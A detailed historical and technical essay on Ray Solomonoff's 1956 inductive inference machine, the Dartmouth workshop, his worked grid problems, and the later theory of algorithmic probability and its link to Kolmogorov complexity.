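# Solomonoff's "An Inductive Inference Machine" (1957) and the theory of induction that grew from it

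## Solomonoff at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) wrote "An Inductive Inference Machine" in the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence, the workshop that gave the field its name. He published a short version in 1957. The paper describes a design for a machine that would learn simple arithmetic from correctly worked examples. Between 1960 and 1964, Solomonoff set out a general mathematical theory of prediction. In *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, Gács and Vitányi (2011) credit him for this theory as the first inventor of algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly a computer program can describe an object.

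### Induction, Bayes' theorem and the universal machine

Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are, whereas induction, or inductive inference, draws probable conclusions about unseen cases from observed ones. If a household robot has ignored sixty requests to cook dinner, it will probably ignore the next one, but logic doesn't guarantee it. The philosopher David Hume made this difficulty famous in the eighteenth century. Induction is also difficult in practice because many patterns fit any set of observations. After 0 1 0 1 0 1 most people expect a 0, but countless other rules produce the same six symbols and then continue differently. Anyone who wants a machine to learn from examples has to specify which of the fitting patterns it should use.

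Probability theory offers part of an answer in Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising belief in a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the prior probability, the probability of H before the data come in. P(D | H) is the probability of the data if H is true, and P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses under consideration.

Suppose a device prints 0s and 1s, and that it either always prints 1 (prior probability 1%) or behaves like a fair coin (99%). It prints five 1s in a row. That result is certain under "always 1" and has a 1-in-32 chance under the fair coin, so the probability of "always 1" rises to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/32), or about 24%. The chance that the next symbol is a 1 is then about 62%, which is the 24% plus half of the remaining 76%. With equal priors, the same five symbols would have raised the probability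 of "always 1" to about 97%. Bayes' theorem does not supply the priors, and with little data the answer depends heavily on them. Solomonoff's later theory is largely an attempt to supply them.

That theory also needed a precise idea of what a machine can do. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. An ordinary Turing machine does one job, but a universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine as part of its input and imitates it, so it can run any program that any computer can run. Turing also proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. Solomonoff learned about these machines in the early 1950s from his friends Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. He later called the translation of formal logic into theorems about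 machines "a real revelation".

### What Solomonoff brought with him

According to Grace Solomonoff's biography, *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), by 1942, when he was about sixteen, Solomonoff had become fascinated by the idea of one technique for solving all problems. He recalled in 1997 that past discoveries interested him less than how people had made them. According to a 1950 letter, he had worked out a way to build a machine that would "think", but it did not work as well as he expected.

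Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago from 1946 to 1950 and also attended the courses of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to base probability on logic. As Solomonoff explained in *Notes on Scientific Method*, Carnap represented each possible universe as a long string of symbols. With d kinds of symbol and strings of length n, there are dⁿ possible universes, so two kinds of symbol and a length of ten give 1,024. Carnap then assigned a probability to every string. To predict, one compares the probabilities of the possible continuations of the string observed so far. Carnap thought that science, strictly speaking, needed no laws beyond this probability function. Choosing the function was the hard part, and this is the problem of priors again.

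The second ingredient came from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in 1948 measured the information in a message by its improbability. A message of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so one with a 1-in-8 chance carries three. Solomonoff saw that one might also work in the other direction, finding the probability of a body of data from the smallest number of bits into which it could be packed. He called this the information packing problem and got stuck on it, because for any string one can devise a code that packs it into a single bit. In 1956 he had no principled way to limit the choice of code.

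By then Solomonoff was working at Technical Research Group, a company in New York, and filling notebooks. Minsky recommended him to the other organisers of the Dartmouth workshop as a "best buy", partly because his notebooks were so thorough that they might supply most of the text for the final report.

### The workshop and its quarrels

Much of what is known about Solomonoff's summer comes from his widow and editor, Grace Solomonoff. She based *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* mainly on his handwritten notes, and she calls the result a "Ray's eye view". She also had letters from the Rockefeller Foundation's files and the notes of Trenchard More, who came for three weeks in place of his teacher, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. The dates and attendance therefore come from more than one source, but her account of who influenced whom relies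 more on her husband's papers and on what his friends remembered decades later.

McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, drew up the proposal with Minsky, Shannon and Rochester. In September 1955 they asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to study artificial intelligence for two months. The foundation gave about half the money. Robert Morison, the responsible director, called it "a modest gamble". (The 2026 biography names the Ford Foundation instead, which must be a slip, given the correspondence with Morison.)

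The workshop ran for about eight weeks, from roughly 18 June to 17 August, according to Solomonoff's notes, though histories often say six. Grace Solomonoff reports that Minsky's and More's records match his. Solomonoff listed twenty people who came at some point, but only he, Minsky and McCarthy stayed throughout, and many of the others came for a day or less. A typical session had between three and about eight people. More's register for the week of 16 July lists only McCarthy, Solomonoff, Tom Etter and More himself. McCarthy later blamed the low attendance on a shortage of money and people's other commitments.

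The group never found a common project. On 7 August McCarthy sounded out his colleagues on chess. Arthur Samuel, who was writing a program to play checkers, thought checkers would do as well; Rochester preferred exercises from a probability textbook; Minsky firmly opposed chess and wanted geometry. Solomonoff objected to all of these proposals because he thought researchers were going too deep into single domains and learning mostly about the peculiarities of each. If McCarthy trained a machine on one system of formal logic, Solomonoff noted, it would learn facts about that system that were unlikely to help with, say, trigonometric identities. He wanted to work lightly on many problems that people can solve and find out what the solutions had in common.

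Specialized programs also had advantages. It was easy to see whether a program for one domain worked, and a sponsor could watch it run. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw finished their paper on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, by the end of that summer. Samuel's checkers program eventually played better than he did. Some specialists also had broader interests; Solomonoff recorded that Samuel was "entirely interested in the learning problem, not so much in checkers". In his closing notes, Solomonoff allowed that his colleagues might arrive at a thinking machine by taking on more and more interesting special problems. He also wrote that the project was not "very suggestive" and listed among its benefits learning how poor most thought in the field was.

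The participants also disagreed about probability, though they divided differently than they had over chess. Most were building systems that reasoned deductively, using heuristics (rules of thumb) to guide the search. Grace Solomonoff describes her husband as the only one who concentrated wholly on induction with probabilistic measures. Some participants sympathised with him, including Oliver Selfridge, a researcher close to the cybernetics movement, who thought deductive logic "rather useless" for certain machines and believed that learning required some statistics. McCarthy disagreed because he thought probabilistic methods would give a machine far too many possibilities to search.

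Solomonoff replied that one badly chosen example could permanently upset a purely logical machine, whereas a single counterexample would do little harm to a probabilistic one. The argument is sound, but it also counts against the machine he was designing that summer. Solomonoff (1956), in *An Inductive Inference Machine*, restricted his simplified design to problems with exactly one right answer, and conceded that a single error in the input could destroy much of its ability to predict. He left the probabilistic version for future work. McCarthy distrusted probability, but a remark he made during the workshop later helped Solomonoff carry out the probabilistic approach.

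### The talk of 10 July

Solomonoff wrote 175 pages on induction during the workshop and gave two talks on the machine, the second on the last day. Minsky, McCarthy, Shannon, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and a visitor named Bill Shutz attended the first, on 10 July. Solomonoff recorded three reactions. Shannon told him to simulate the machine by hand. McCarthy worried about how long some of the searches might take. Minsky was happy to add many ad hoc mechanisms wherever they were useful, but Solomonoff strongly disagreed.

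The report Solomonoff finished five weeks later shows that all three comments addressed real features of his design. In it he simulates the machine by hand on twenty sample problems, working out its response to each, though it is unknown whether he did so because of Shannon's advice. He accepted McCarthy's point, admitting that the machine finds its patterns by an exhaustive search that is "not particularly efficient". He conceded nothing to Minsky, and the first advantage he claims for the approach is that it needs no special apparatus for difficult problems, unlike machines built for chess, checkers or theorem proving. He expected a machine that had worked its way up through mathematics to learn chess without additional devices, much as a person would.

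Minsky later said that Solomonoff's talk and paper had changed his direction. In the early 1950s he had worked on theories of how neural networks, which are connected simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells, might learn. In a 2010 memorial note he wrote that none of these theories had seemed likely to lead to high-level ideas, and that once Solomonoff showed him the symbolic "inductive inference scheme", it "completely replaced my older approach". He repeated this in a recorded conversation in 2011. Minsky became a leading advocate of symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols according to rules, so if his account is right, the paper had a large indirect effect even though almost nobody read it.

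Minsky's statement deserves some weight because he was describing his own change of mind. But he made it more than fifty years later, first in a tribute after Solomonoff's death and then in a conversation with Solomonoff's widow, Grace. Historians usually trace the shift towards symbolic methods to Newell and Simon, and Grace Solomonoff agrees that they were by far the most influential participants in that shift. Minsky had also been sketching his own geometry machine that summer, and he told the writer Pamela McCorduck that this was why the Logic Theorist had not much impressed him. His admiration for Solomonoff also had limits. In the 2011 conversation he praised Solomonoff's later general theory of induction as a solution to old philosophical problems, but then said he was not sure it was "a good line to pursue".

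Simon also remembered the paper, later calling it "a very imaginative proposal" and recalling that the system was meant to learn many different skills by studying solved problems. He had a copy, since Solomonoff mailed him corrections to it that winter. According to Grace Solomonoff, the paper did not influence Simon's work.

### The versions of the paper

The report that Solomonoff handed out at Dartmouth is dated 14 August 1956. McCarthy meant to have it presented that September at a symposium on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sponsored by the Institute of Radio Engineers (IRE), but he missed a deadline. The proceedings include a paper on the Logic Theorist and one by Rochester and colleagues on simulated nerve cells, but Solomonoff could only hand out copies of his report. Calvin Mooers, who ran a small information-retrieval company, read it there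 and soon offered Solomonoff a job. In November, McCarthy also sent the report to Morison as evidence of what the foundation's money had produced.

On 28 December 1956 Solomonoff mailed Simon a set of errata, a preface and a second appendix. The appendix uses Bayes' theorem to replace the formula by which the machine scores its patterns, so the most explicitly Bayesian pages of the report reached readers only after the workshop. A much shorter version appeared in 1957 in the information theory section of the *IRE Convention Record*, pages 56 to 62. The full report stayed unpublished for decades. A retyped edition, with publication notes that Grace Solomonoff added in 2026, incorporates the errata, the preface and the second appendix into the August text. The preface in that edition, which compares the machine with the linguist Noam Chomsky's work on English grammar, was therefore sent out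 in December.

Sources disagree about where Solomonoff presented the paper. The 2026 notes mention circulation at the "IRE Convention 1956", which is almost certainly a loose name for the September symposium at MIT. Grace Solomonoff's biography places the 1957 version at an "IRE western conference", but Gács and Vitányi write that he presented it at the IRE Convention. Their account is more likely, because the biography's own reference list cites the *IRE Convention Record* and the IRE held its national convention in New York in March 1957. *Ray Solomonoff*, a bibliography from Royal Holloway, the London college where he later held a visiting post, also cites the *Record*.

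## How the inductive inference machine works

The machine that Solomonoff designed at Dartmouth fills in blanks. Its input is a grid of seven rows and ten columns in which every square holds one symbol: a 0, a 1, a sign such as "=" or "~", or a space. It first receives grids that contain correctly worked problems. Then it receives grids with one or more blank squares (□) and has to supply the missing symbols. Nobody tells it what the signs mean. Two worked examples and a problem look like this, without the empty squares around them:

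```
=  1 0 0 1        ~  0 1 0 1        =  0 0 1 0
   1 0 0 1           1 0 1 0           □ □ □ 0
```

After "=", the lower row repeats the upper one. After "~", the lower row has a 1 beneath every 0 and a 0 beneath every 1. With nine kinds of symbol there are 9⁷⁰ possible grids, so memorising whole grids would be of little use.

Solomonoff gave the rules and sample problems in the August report and revised the scoring in the December appendix. *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff* gives identical abstracts for the report and the shorter 1957 version, so both evidently describe the same simplified machine. The 1957 version also drew on a paper that Chomsky read at the MIT symposium in September 1956, according to Gács and Vitányi.

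### Patterns and their parts

The basic unit is the n-gram. In modern language modelling an n-gram is a run of n words, but Solomonoff's is a spatial arrangement of n symbols on the grid. A prediction n-gram has one symbol marked as the one to be predicted from the others. Solomonoff drew a box around that symbol; an asterisk does the same job in these three patterns:

```
1          =  1          ~  1
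1*            1*            0*
```

The first pattern predicts a 1 beneath every 1. The second predicts a 1 only where an "=" stands to the left of the upper 1, and the third predicts a 0 beneath a 1 that follows "~". A prediction n-gram is consistent as long as the machine has found no counterexample, which is the same arrangement with a different symbol in the marked square. After one counterexample, the machine never uses the pattern again.

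Testing a pattern against the stored grids is routine, but Solomonoff thought finding patterns worth testing was the difficult step. He proposed building them from parts that had already proved useful. These parts are n-grams, and an ordered list of them is an n-tuple. A structure is a template of numbered grid positions that determines where the parts go.

To "multiply" an n-tuple by a structure, the machine picks one symbol from each part. It puts the symbol from the first part in every square numbered 1, the symbol from the second part in every square numbered 2, and so on, and the rest of each part comes along in its usual position. If two symbols land on the same square, the machine rejects the result. Take the structure "1 2", which is two adjacent squares in a row, and an n-tuple whose first part is "~" and whose second part is a 0 above a 1. The "~" goes into square 1. Either the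 0 or the 1 can go into square 2, so the multiplication gives two patterns:

```
~  0                 0
   1              ~  1
```

The one on the left is part of the rule for "~", while the one on the right never occurs in the examples and would be of no use to the machine.

The simplified machine has four other ways of making new material. It can join two n-grams into an n-tuple, or run the multiplication backwards to recover an n-tuple from an n-gram and a structure. It can make a close variant of a structure, for example by opening a gap between two adjacent squares. It can also turn an n-gram into a prediction n-gram by marking one of its symbols.

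### The working cycle

At the start the machine has only single symbols and a structure consisting of one square. It then works as follows.

1. When it receives a worked example, it stores the grid and waits.
2. When it receives a problem, it stores that too, scans everything that has arrived since the previous problem, and drops the patterns that the new material contradicts.
3. It looks for a consistent pattern that fits the blank. If it finds one, it makes the prediction.
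4. If it finds none, it builds new patterns that fit the blank, in rough order of expected utility, and checks them against every grid it has ever stored.
5. It rescores the patterns and all their parts. If the blank is still empty, it goes back to building.

When two consistent patterns fit the same blank but disagree, the machine follows the one with more "cases", which are blanks to which a pattern has applied. If the cases are equal, it compares "counts", the number of times each arrangement has appeared in the grids. If those are equal too, it gives no answer. In another passage, Solomonoff suggests dividing the probability instead, though he leaves this out of the final rules. Patterns with counts of 9 and 7 would then give their answers probabilities of 9/16 and 7/16.

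### Utility

Utility is the machine's score for how useful a pattern or part has been, or is likely to be, in prediction. For a pattern it is roughly the share of all blanks to which the pattern has applied, and it drops to zero if the pattern becomes inconsistent. A new pattern has no record, so the machine estimates its utility from the structure and the n-tuple that produced it. In the August text, the estimate is a weighted sum of their two utilities. Both weights start at 0.5, which makes the estimate a plain average, and the machine later adjusts them to fit its experience. The pattern's own record then gradually takes over:

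U = (C + W × prior estimate) / (t + W)

C is the number of cases the pattern has had, t is the number of blanks the machine has seen so far, and W is the weight of the prior estimate. For example, using invented numbers rather than Solomonoff's, if the prior estimate is 0.2, W is 10, and the pattern has applied to 20 of 40 blanks, its utility is (20 + 2) / 50, or 0.44, which is between the inherited 0.2 and the observed 0.5. In effect, the formula treats the prior estimate as ten extra blanks, two of which the pattern applied to. After 400 blanks and 200 cases, the utility would be about 0.49, and the prior estimate would hardly matter.

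Solomonoff calculated W by dividing the estimate by the mean square error of earlier such estimates, so W was larger when those had been accurate. He seems to have been dissatisfied with this, since he probably wrote the note on the manuscript that the meaning of W "is not clear".

The machine also uses the records of patterns to score their parts. It sets the utilities of structures and n-tuples so that, combined, they match the records of the patterns built from them as closely as possible. A part that appears in many successful patterns therefore gets a high utility, and the next pattern built from it gets a higher initial estimate and is tried earlier. A structure close to a successful one also inherits some of its utility.

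The December appendix multiplies the utilities of the parts instead of adding them. Solomonoff's first reason was that adding gives a high estimate to anything combined with a very good structure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a structure has utility 0.8 and two n-tuples have 0.6 and 0.01. Averaging gives estimates of 0.70 and about 0.41, so the nearly worthless n-tuple still looks promising. Multiplying gives 0.48 and 0.008.

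His other reasons concern accuracy. He thought one could estimate such prior values only to an order of magnitude, which suits a method that works with their logarithms. Fitting the sums also gives estimates that are accurate for high utilities but proportionally very poor for low ones, so once the machine ran out of good patterns, it would have to choose among the poor ones almost blindly. The full Bayesian formula in the appendix needs one integral for every pairing of a structure with an n-tuple. Solomonoff expected to use it mainly for checking simpler approximations, and he conceded that his repeated use of Bayes' theorem was "certainly open to question".

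### The twenty problems

Of the twenty items in Solomonoff's hand simulation, five are complete examples and fifteen contain a blank. The first is an example of copying, with 1 0 1 after the "=" and 1 0 1 beneath. Three of the next items are:

```
Problem 2        Problem 3          Problem 4
=  0 □           =  0 0 1 1         =  0 0 1 1 0
   0 1              0 □ 1 1            0 0 □ 1 0
```

On problem 2 the machine first tries single symbols, which fail because a lone marked 0 would mean that every square holds a 0. It then builds pairs. Three of the pairs that fit the blank are consistent: a 1 above a 1, a 1 to the right of a 0, and a 1 diagonally up and to the right of a 0. All three correctly predict 1. Two of them are coincidences, but the machine cannot distinguish them from the real rule after one example.

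Problem 3 refutes both coincidences and exposes another. One surviving pattern predicts a 0 beneath a 0, and the other predicts a 1 diagonally down and to the right of a 0. Their predictions for the blank differ and neither has any cases, so the machine compares counts, finds a tie and gives no answer. (Solomonoff gives both counts as zero. By his definition, both arrangements have already appeared more than once, but equally often, so the counts are still tied.) Problem 4 contains a counterexample to the diagonal pattern, and the machine answers problems 4 and 5 correctly with the rule that a 1 goes with a 1 in the same column.

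The machine produces the answers Solomonoff gives only if it ignores the empty squares around a problem. He counts the space as a symbol, and a 1 in the lower row will usually have a space beneath it. Under his definition of consistency, that space is a counterexample to the copying rule.

Items 6 to 9 are worked examples of "~". They contradict the copying rule the machine learned for "=", so the rule is now false in its current form. Its utility falls to zero, and the utilities of its parts also fall.

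```
Problem 10       Problem 12         Problem 15
~  □ 1 1         ~  1 □ 0 1         ~  0 0 1 1
   1 0 0            0 1 1 0            1 1 □ 0
```

By problem 10 every two-symbol pattern has failed, so the machine has to build three-symbol patterns from its basic symbols. It finds one that places a 0 to the right of a "~" and above a 1, and correctly answers 0. When "=" returns on problem 11, the machine relearns copying in a narrower form that includes the "=".

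Problem 12 shows the method at its best. The blank is now one square further from the "~", and no compact three-symbol pattern fits. But the structure "1 2" has worked well, so the machine tries similar structures, including one with a gap in the middle. It multiplies the same useful parts by the structure with the gap and gets a pattern that correctly predicts 0.

In problem 15 the blank has moved another square along, and the machine could stretch the structure again. It has a cheaper option:

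```
0  1
1  0*
```

This pattern gets a higher prior estimate because both its columns are familiar pairs. It gives the right answer, 0, without using the "~", and a similar pattern does the same on problem 16. Solomonoff wanted the machine to connect the operation with its sign, but accepted that it would always use the simplest method until a problem required a better one. The shortcut is reasonable on the evidence so far, because only "~" problems have put a 0 above a 1, and the neighbouring column therefore identifies the operation as well as the sign does.

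It stops being reasonable on problem 17, which introduces a new sign for the Boolean sum. The bottom digit should be 1 if either digit above it is 1, and otherwise 0:

```
⊕  1 1 0 0 1
   0 1 1 0 0
   1 1 1 □ 1
```

Both digits above the blank are 0, so the correct answer is 0, but the machine applies an inversion pattern to the lower two rows and predicts 1. Solomonoff records this prediction without mentioning that it is wrong. The machine then gets problems 18 to 20 right, for a total of thirteen correct answers, one abstention and one error. Its answers clearly depend on the sign only in problems 10 to 14.

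The series is the start of what Solomonoff called a training sequence, a set of examples and problems ordered so that what the machine learns early helps with what comes later. Problems 15 to 17 suggest how much the choice of problems matters, because the machine will learn what a sign means only if the teacher includes problems it cannot solve without knowing it. Solomonoff thought the same analysis could help in teaching children, since it shows the size of the "logical jumps" between lessons. He kept the idea for the rest of his career, and in a 2002 abstract he called the training sequence perhaps the most critical component of his later learning system.

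### Limits and ambitions

The exhaustive search that had worried McCarthy grows quickly. On problem 2, with only three symbols, the machine forms 36 ordered pairs of parts before placing any of them on the grid. The rule about counterexamples makes the machine vulnerable to a single error. If one misprinted example had a 0 beneath a 1 that follows "=", the machine would permanently lose the correct copying pattern. In a note dated 1980, Solomonoff recalled "very important" difficulties with the 1956 model and thought they concerned how it evaluated utility.

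It is unclear how much arithmetic the simplified machine could learn. None of the twenty items involves ordinary addition. Solomonoff expected the machine to learn addition if the examples included a line showing the carries, but he had not looked closely at addition without that line and was not certain that the machine could learn it. His evaluation credits the machine with arithmetic "up to addition and subtraction", but he also lists subtraction first among future problems. It is safer to treat subtraction as a future problem, since he never works through an example of it.

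The rest of that list goes from multiplication, algebra and calculus to theorem proving and translating English into logical form. To handle these tasks, Solomonoff planned to let n-tuples contain sets, structures and other n-tuples, so that the machine could define the number r, for instance, as the set of all sets of r objects. He expected such machines eventually to play chess and answer questions in English. He also thought them particularly suited to improving themselves, because their rules for making new abstractions would often have the same form as the abstractions, and they could work on both in the same way.

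The report does not discuss dangers, even in connection with self-improvement. According to Grace Solomonoff, Ray Solomonoff had earlier, as a student, called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, but nobody responded.

In the preface Solomonoff describes the machine in "almost sufficient detail for programming", but neither the report nor Grace Solomonoff's biography mentions anyone programming it. All the evidence for its behaviour therefore comes from his hand simulation. His slips on problems 3 and 17 of the simulation are the kind that a running program would have exposed.

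### The claim to be first

Solomonoff's paper was not the first on machine learning in the ordinary sense of the term, although both the title and the text of History of Information's *Solomonoff Publishes the First Paper on Machine Learning* say it was. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark published a computer simulation of a self-organising network in 1954, in another IRE publication. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) already referred to considerable theoretical and experimental work on how nets of artificial neurons might form concepts. By 1955 Samuel had a checkers program that improved with experience, although he did not publish his paper on it until 1959.

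The reuse of successful parts also had a precedent. In 1955 Selfridge proposed a program that would learn to distinguish letters by trying random sequences of operations on their images, keeping the informative sequences and building new ones like them. He considered that last step the crucial point of learning, much as Solomonoff did a year later.

In notes added to the report in 2026, Grace Solomonoff makes a narrower claim, that it is the first known full report of a *general* machine learning system, because earlier programs were written only for specific applications such as checkers. This claim is easier to defend, since Samuel's program played only one game and Selfridge's proposal dealt with images, whereas Solomonoff set out rules, a scoring method and a training sequence that he meant to extend from copying digits to proving theorems. Her description of earlier programs fits the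 neural networks of the time less well, because they were not built for a single application. The claim also depends on counting an unbuilt design as a system and on judging its generality by Solomonoff's plans, since the worked examples cover only three operations on rows of 0s and 1s.

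## From the machine to algorithmic probability, 1957 to 1978

The machine of 1956 estimated the utility of a new pattern from the records of its parts, but at the start the parts had no records, so Solomonoff chose starting values. With d kinds of symbol, each symbol got a utility of 1/d and the one-square structure got 0.5. He thought the other values could be "almost arbitrary" because experience would soon correct them. Experience does correct the values of parts that the machine uses often, but it helps much less when no known pattern fits a blank and the machine has to choose among untried ones. Solomonoff lacked a principled prior for patterns without a record. In his 1980 note on the machine's difficulties, he guessed that a different definition of utility would remove most of them.

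### The steps to 1960

One step came from McCarthy, who argued in a talk at Dartmouth that every mathematical problem amounts to running a Turing machine backwards, that is, finding an input p such that M(p) = s for a given machine M and desired output s. Solomonoff asked him about induction, where the task is to continue a long sequence of symbols describing events in the world. The next day McCarthy asked him to suppose that they came upon a computer in an old house and that it was printing exactly that sequence. He asked whether Solomonoff wouldn't bet that the next symbol it printed would be correct.

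The story comes from Solomonoff's 1997 memoir, *The Discovery of Algorithmic Probability*, which Grace Solomonoff quotes. She also cites a long note from 23 July 1956 in which he wrote that the idea "may, indeed, work", so he had already made the connection by then. Gács and Vitányi report that the participants did not pursue the idea further that summer.

McCarthy's remark turns prediction into a search for programs, but many programs print the same opening symbols and then diverge. Foresight Institute's *Ray Solomonoff 1926–2009* extends the picture to a very big house that holds every possible computer. A visitor would find countless machines that had printed the right sequence so far but were about to print different symbols. To bet sensibly on the next symbol, the visitor would need to know how much to trust each machine.

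The information packing problem suggested a measure of trust, the number of bits a description takes. The freedom to pick a code to suit the data had defeated Solomonoff, but choosing a universal Turing machine in advance removes most of that freedom. Anyone who wants a single bit to stand for a long string must also supply decoding instructions, which will be about as long as the string unless it has some regularity.

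Solomonoff got closer to a usable theory by using Chomsky's grammars. An ordinary formal grammar is a set of rules that generates the sentences of a language and nothing else. Solomonoff attached probabilities to the rules, so that each string has some probability of being a sentence. For example, a grammar might have two equally likely rules: write "ab" and stop, or put an "a" before and a "b" after whatever the next choice produces. It generates "ab" with probability 1/2, "aabb" with probability 1/4 and "aaabbb" with probability 1/8.

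Inferring such a grammar from sample sentences requires balancing simplicity against fit to the sample. A grammar that permits every string is simple but makes the sample improbable. Listing only the observed sentences makes the sample probable, but the list is long and predicts nothing new. In a 1959 report, according to his own abstract, Solomonoff used the prior likelihood of a language to measure its complexity and applied Bayes' theorem. Programs for a universal machine generalise the approach, because a program can express any rule that a computer can follow.

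Mooers got a grant for this work. He had written to Solomonoff that he would arrange support for "purely speculative thinking", paid for out of an interest in information retrieval. Around 1958 Solomonoff joined Mooers's Zator Company full time. According to Gács and Vitányi, the company occupied a few rooms in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was funded mainly by the military, and employed Mooers, his wife, Solomonoff and a secretary.

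Most of the evidence for this route is Solomonoff's own testimony. His memoir recounts the packing problem, McCarthy's remark and the discovery of Turing machines, and its abstract lists Carnap, Chomsky, Shannon, McCarthy and Minsky among the major influences. Grace Solomonoff calls the probabilistic grammars "the breakthrough he needed" and sees "glimmers" of the later theory in his 1956 idea of solving one problem by different methods.

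The December 1956 appendix can also be interpreted as a forerunner of the later theory. In it, Solomonoff multiplied the utilities of a pattern's parts, and multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding code lengths. For example, if a structure has utility 1/8 and an n-tuple has utility 1/4, the product is 1/32, which corresponds to 3 + 2 = 5 bits. But Solomonoff gave practical reasons for multiplying, and the machine adjusted its utilities to its experience, whereas a program has the same length whatever the data are.

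### Weighing programs by length

Solomonoff set out the new theory in a Zator report of February 1960 and revised it that November. A sequence counts as simple, and gets a high prior probability, if a short program makes a universal machine print it. If the shortest such program has N bits, the sequence gets the probability 2⁻ᴺ, which is the chance that N tosses of a fair coin would spell out the program.

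In the same report he found this too narrow. If there are several ways of describing a sequence, he argued, each should carry some weight. The fuller formula adds them up:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|s|)

The sum runs over all programs s whose output begins with x, and |s| is the length of s in bits. To prevent double counting, it excludes any program that would still produce x without its last bit. The result, called the algorithmic probability of x or the universal prior, is the probability that a universal machine fed random bits produces output beginning with x.

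To predict the next symbol, one compares the probabilities of the possible continuations. Suppose only three programs reproduce the data so far and print another symbol. Programs of 5 and 7 bits continue with 0, and one of 8 bits continues with 1. The weights for 0 are 1/32 and 1/128, which add up to 10/256, and the weight for 1 is 1/256. The next symbol is therefore 0 with probability 10/11, or about 91%. Counting only the shortest program for each continuation would give 8/9.

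Algorithmic probability applies Bayes' theorem with programs as the hypotheses. Each program has a prior set by its length and is eliminated if its output contradicts the data. A misprint does less damage than it did to the 1956 machine, because a slightly longer program can always follow the rule except at one position. Specifying one position in a thousand takes about ten extra bits, so a rule that accounts for the rest of a long sequence easily survives.

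Gács and Vitányi describe technical gaps that remained in the 1960 report. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, so if each has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the weights for each length sum to 1 and the total over all lengths is infinite. Solomonoff avoided this with an ad hoc factor that shrinks as strings get longer. Probabilities based only on shortest descriptions are also always powers of two, so they can't equal a value such as 10/11, which the theory should be able to give. He dealt much better with a third objection, that the result depends on the choice of machine.

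### The choice of machine

Any universal machine can imitate any other if its input begins with a translating program. If the translator from machine B to machine A takes c bits, every program for B has an equivalent for A that is c bits longer. The algorithmic probability of any string on A is therefore at least 2⁻ᶜ times its probability on B, and this factor is the same for every string. This result is the invariance theorem, one of the foundations of algorithmic information theory.

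A constant factor can still be enormous. A 10-bit translator allows a factor of 1,024, and a 100-bit translator allows one of about 10³⁰. With little data, the choice of machine can reverse a prediction. Suppose that on a second machine the three programs in the example take 6, 8 and 3 bits instead of 5, 7 and 8. Then the probability of 0 is only 5/37, or about 14%. More data would eventually rule out the wrong programs, but someone who had to bet on the next symbol before then would make opposite bets depending on the machine. In 1960 Solomonoff was suitably cautious, calling it "somewhat plausible" that predictions would be largely independent of the machine, provided that the sequence contained enough information.

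Solomonoff later treated the prior's dependence on the choice of machine as useful. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, he recommended giving the machine short codes for concepts that a researcher already believes are relevant, which reduces the expected error if the researcher is right. In his 2003 Kolmogorov Lecture, he said that good predictions usually require a different universal distribution for each field of problems. Choosing a prior therefore still requires judgement, which the theory moves into the choice of machine. The invariance theorem limits how much that choice can matter in the long run.

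### The papers of 1964

The journal version appeared in two parts. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) treated induction as the extrapolation of one very long sequence containing all the relevant information. He thought almost every induction problem could take this form. His four models include a formula that adds up the probabilities of all continuations of a given length and takes the limit, a universal machine with random input, and a weighted combination of all computable ways of assigning conditional probabilities.

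Solomonoff had what he called strong heuristic arguments that the last three models were equivalent, and he thought the first probably agreed with them. He warned in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented". By 1967 he considered all four effectively equivalent, at varying levels of rigour, and reported that they gave the correct probabilities for sufficiently long sequences.

Part II applies the models to three problems. The first, which he treated most rigorously, is a Bernoulli sequence, in which each symbol is independent of the others and has the same unknown probability, as with tosses of a bent coin. A general theory of induction should give a sensible answer in so simple a case. The answer here is Laplace's rule of succession, from classical probability theory. After s successes in n trials, the probability of another success is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If a coin has landed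 heads on all sixty tosses so far, the rule gives a probability of 61/62, or about 98%, that the next toss will also be heads.

For the second problem, Solomonoff chose a kind of Markov chain, a sequence in which the probability of each symbol depends on the symbols just before it, and used less certain approximations. The third problem returns to Chomsky's work and looks for the best phrase-structure grammar for a given set of strings. Solomonoff judged the resulting grammars plausible, but he called his model "admittedly inadequate" and hoped that publishing it would prompt somebody to improve it. The three cases show that one formula can be applied to very different problems, but the evidence gets weaker as the problems become more interesting.

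### Kolmogorov and Levin

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov reached the central idea independently. He lectured on the complexity of descriptions in Moscow in the early 1960s, and in a 1965 paper he defined what is now called Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed universal machine. He also proved that changing the machine alters this length by at most a constant. Kolmogorov wanted to know how much information an object contains and what makes it random, whereas Solomonoff wanted to predict and arrived at complexity while searching for a prior.

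Solomonoff clearly published first, in his own reports, and Minsky discussed the findings at a symposium in April 1961. Kolmogorov acknowledged Solomonoff's priority. He said he had reached similar conclusions in 1963–1964, before learning of Solomonoff's work, and described the basic discovery as one he had made "independently from and simultaneously with R. Solomonoff". According to Gács and Vitányi, Solomonoff's publications apparently attracted little attention until Kolmogorov began citing them in 1968. Gregory Chaitin, the third inventor of the field, published his definition in 1969.

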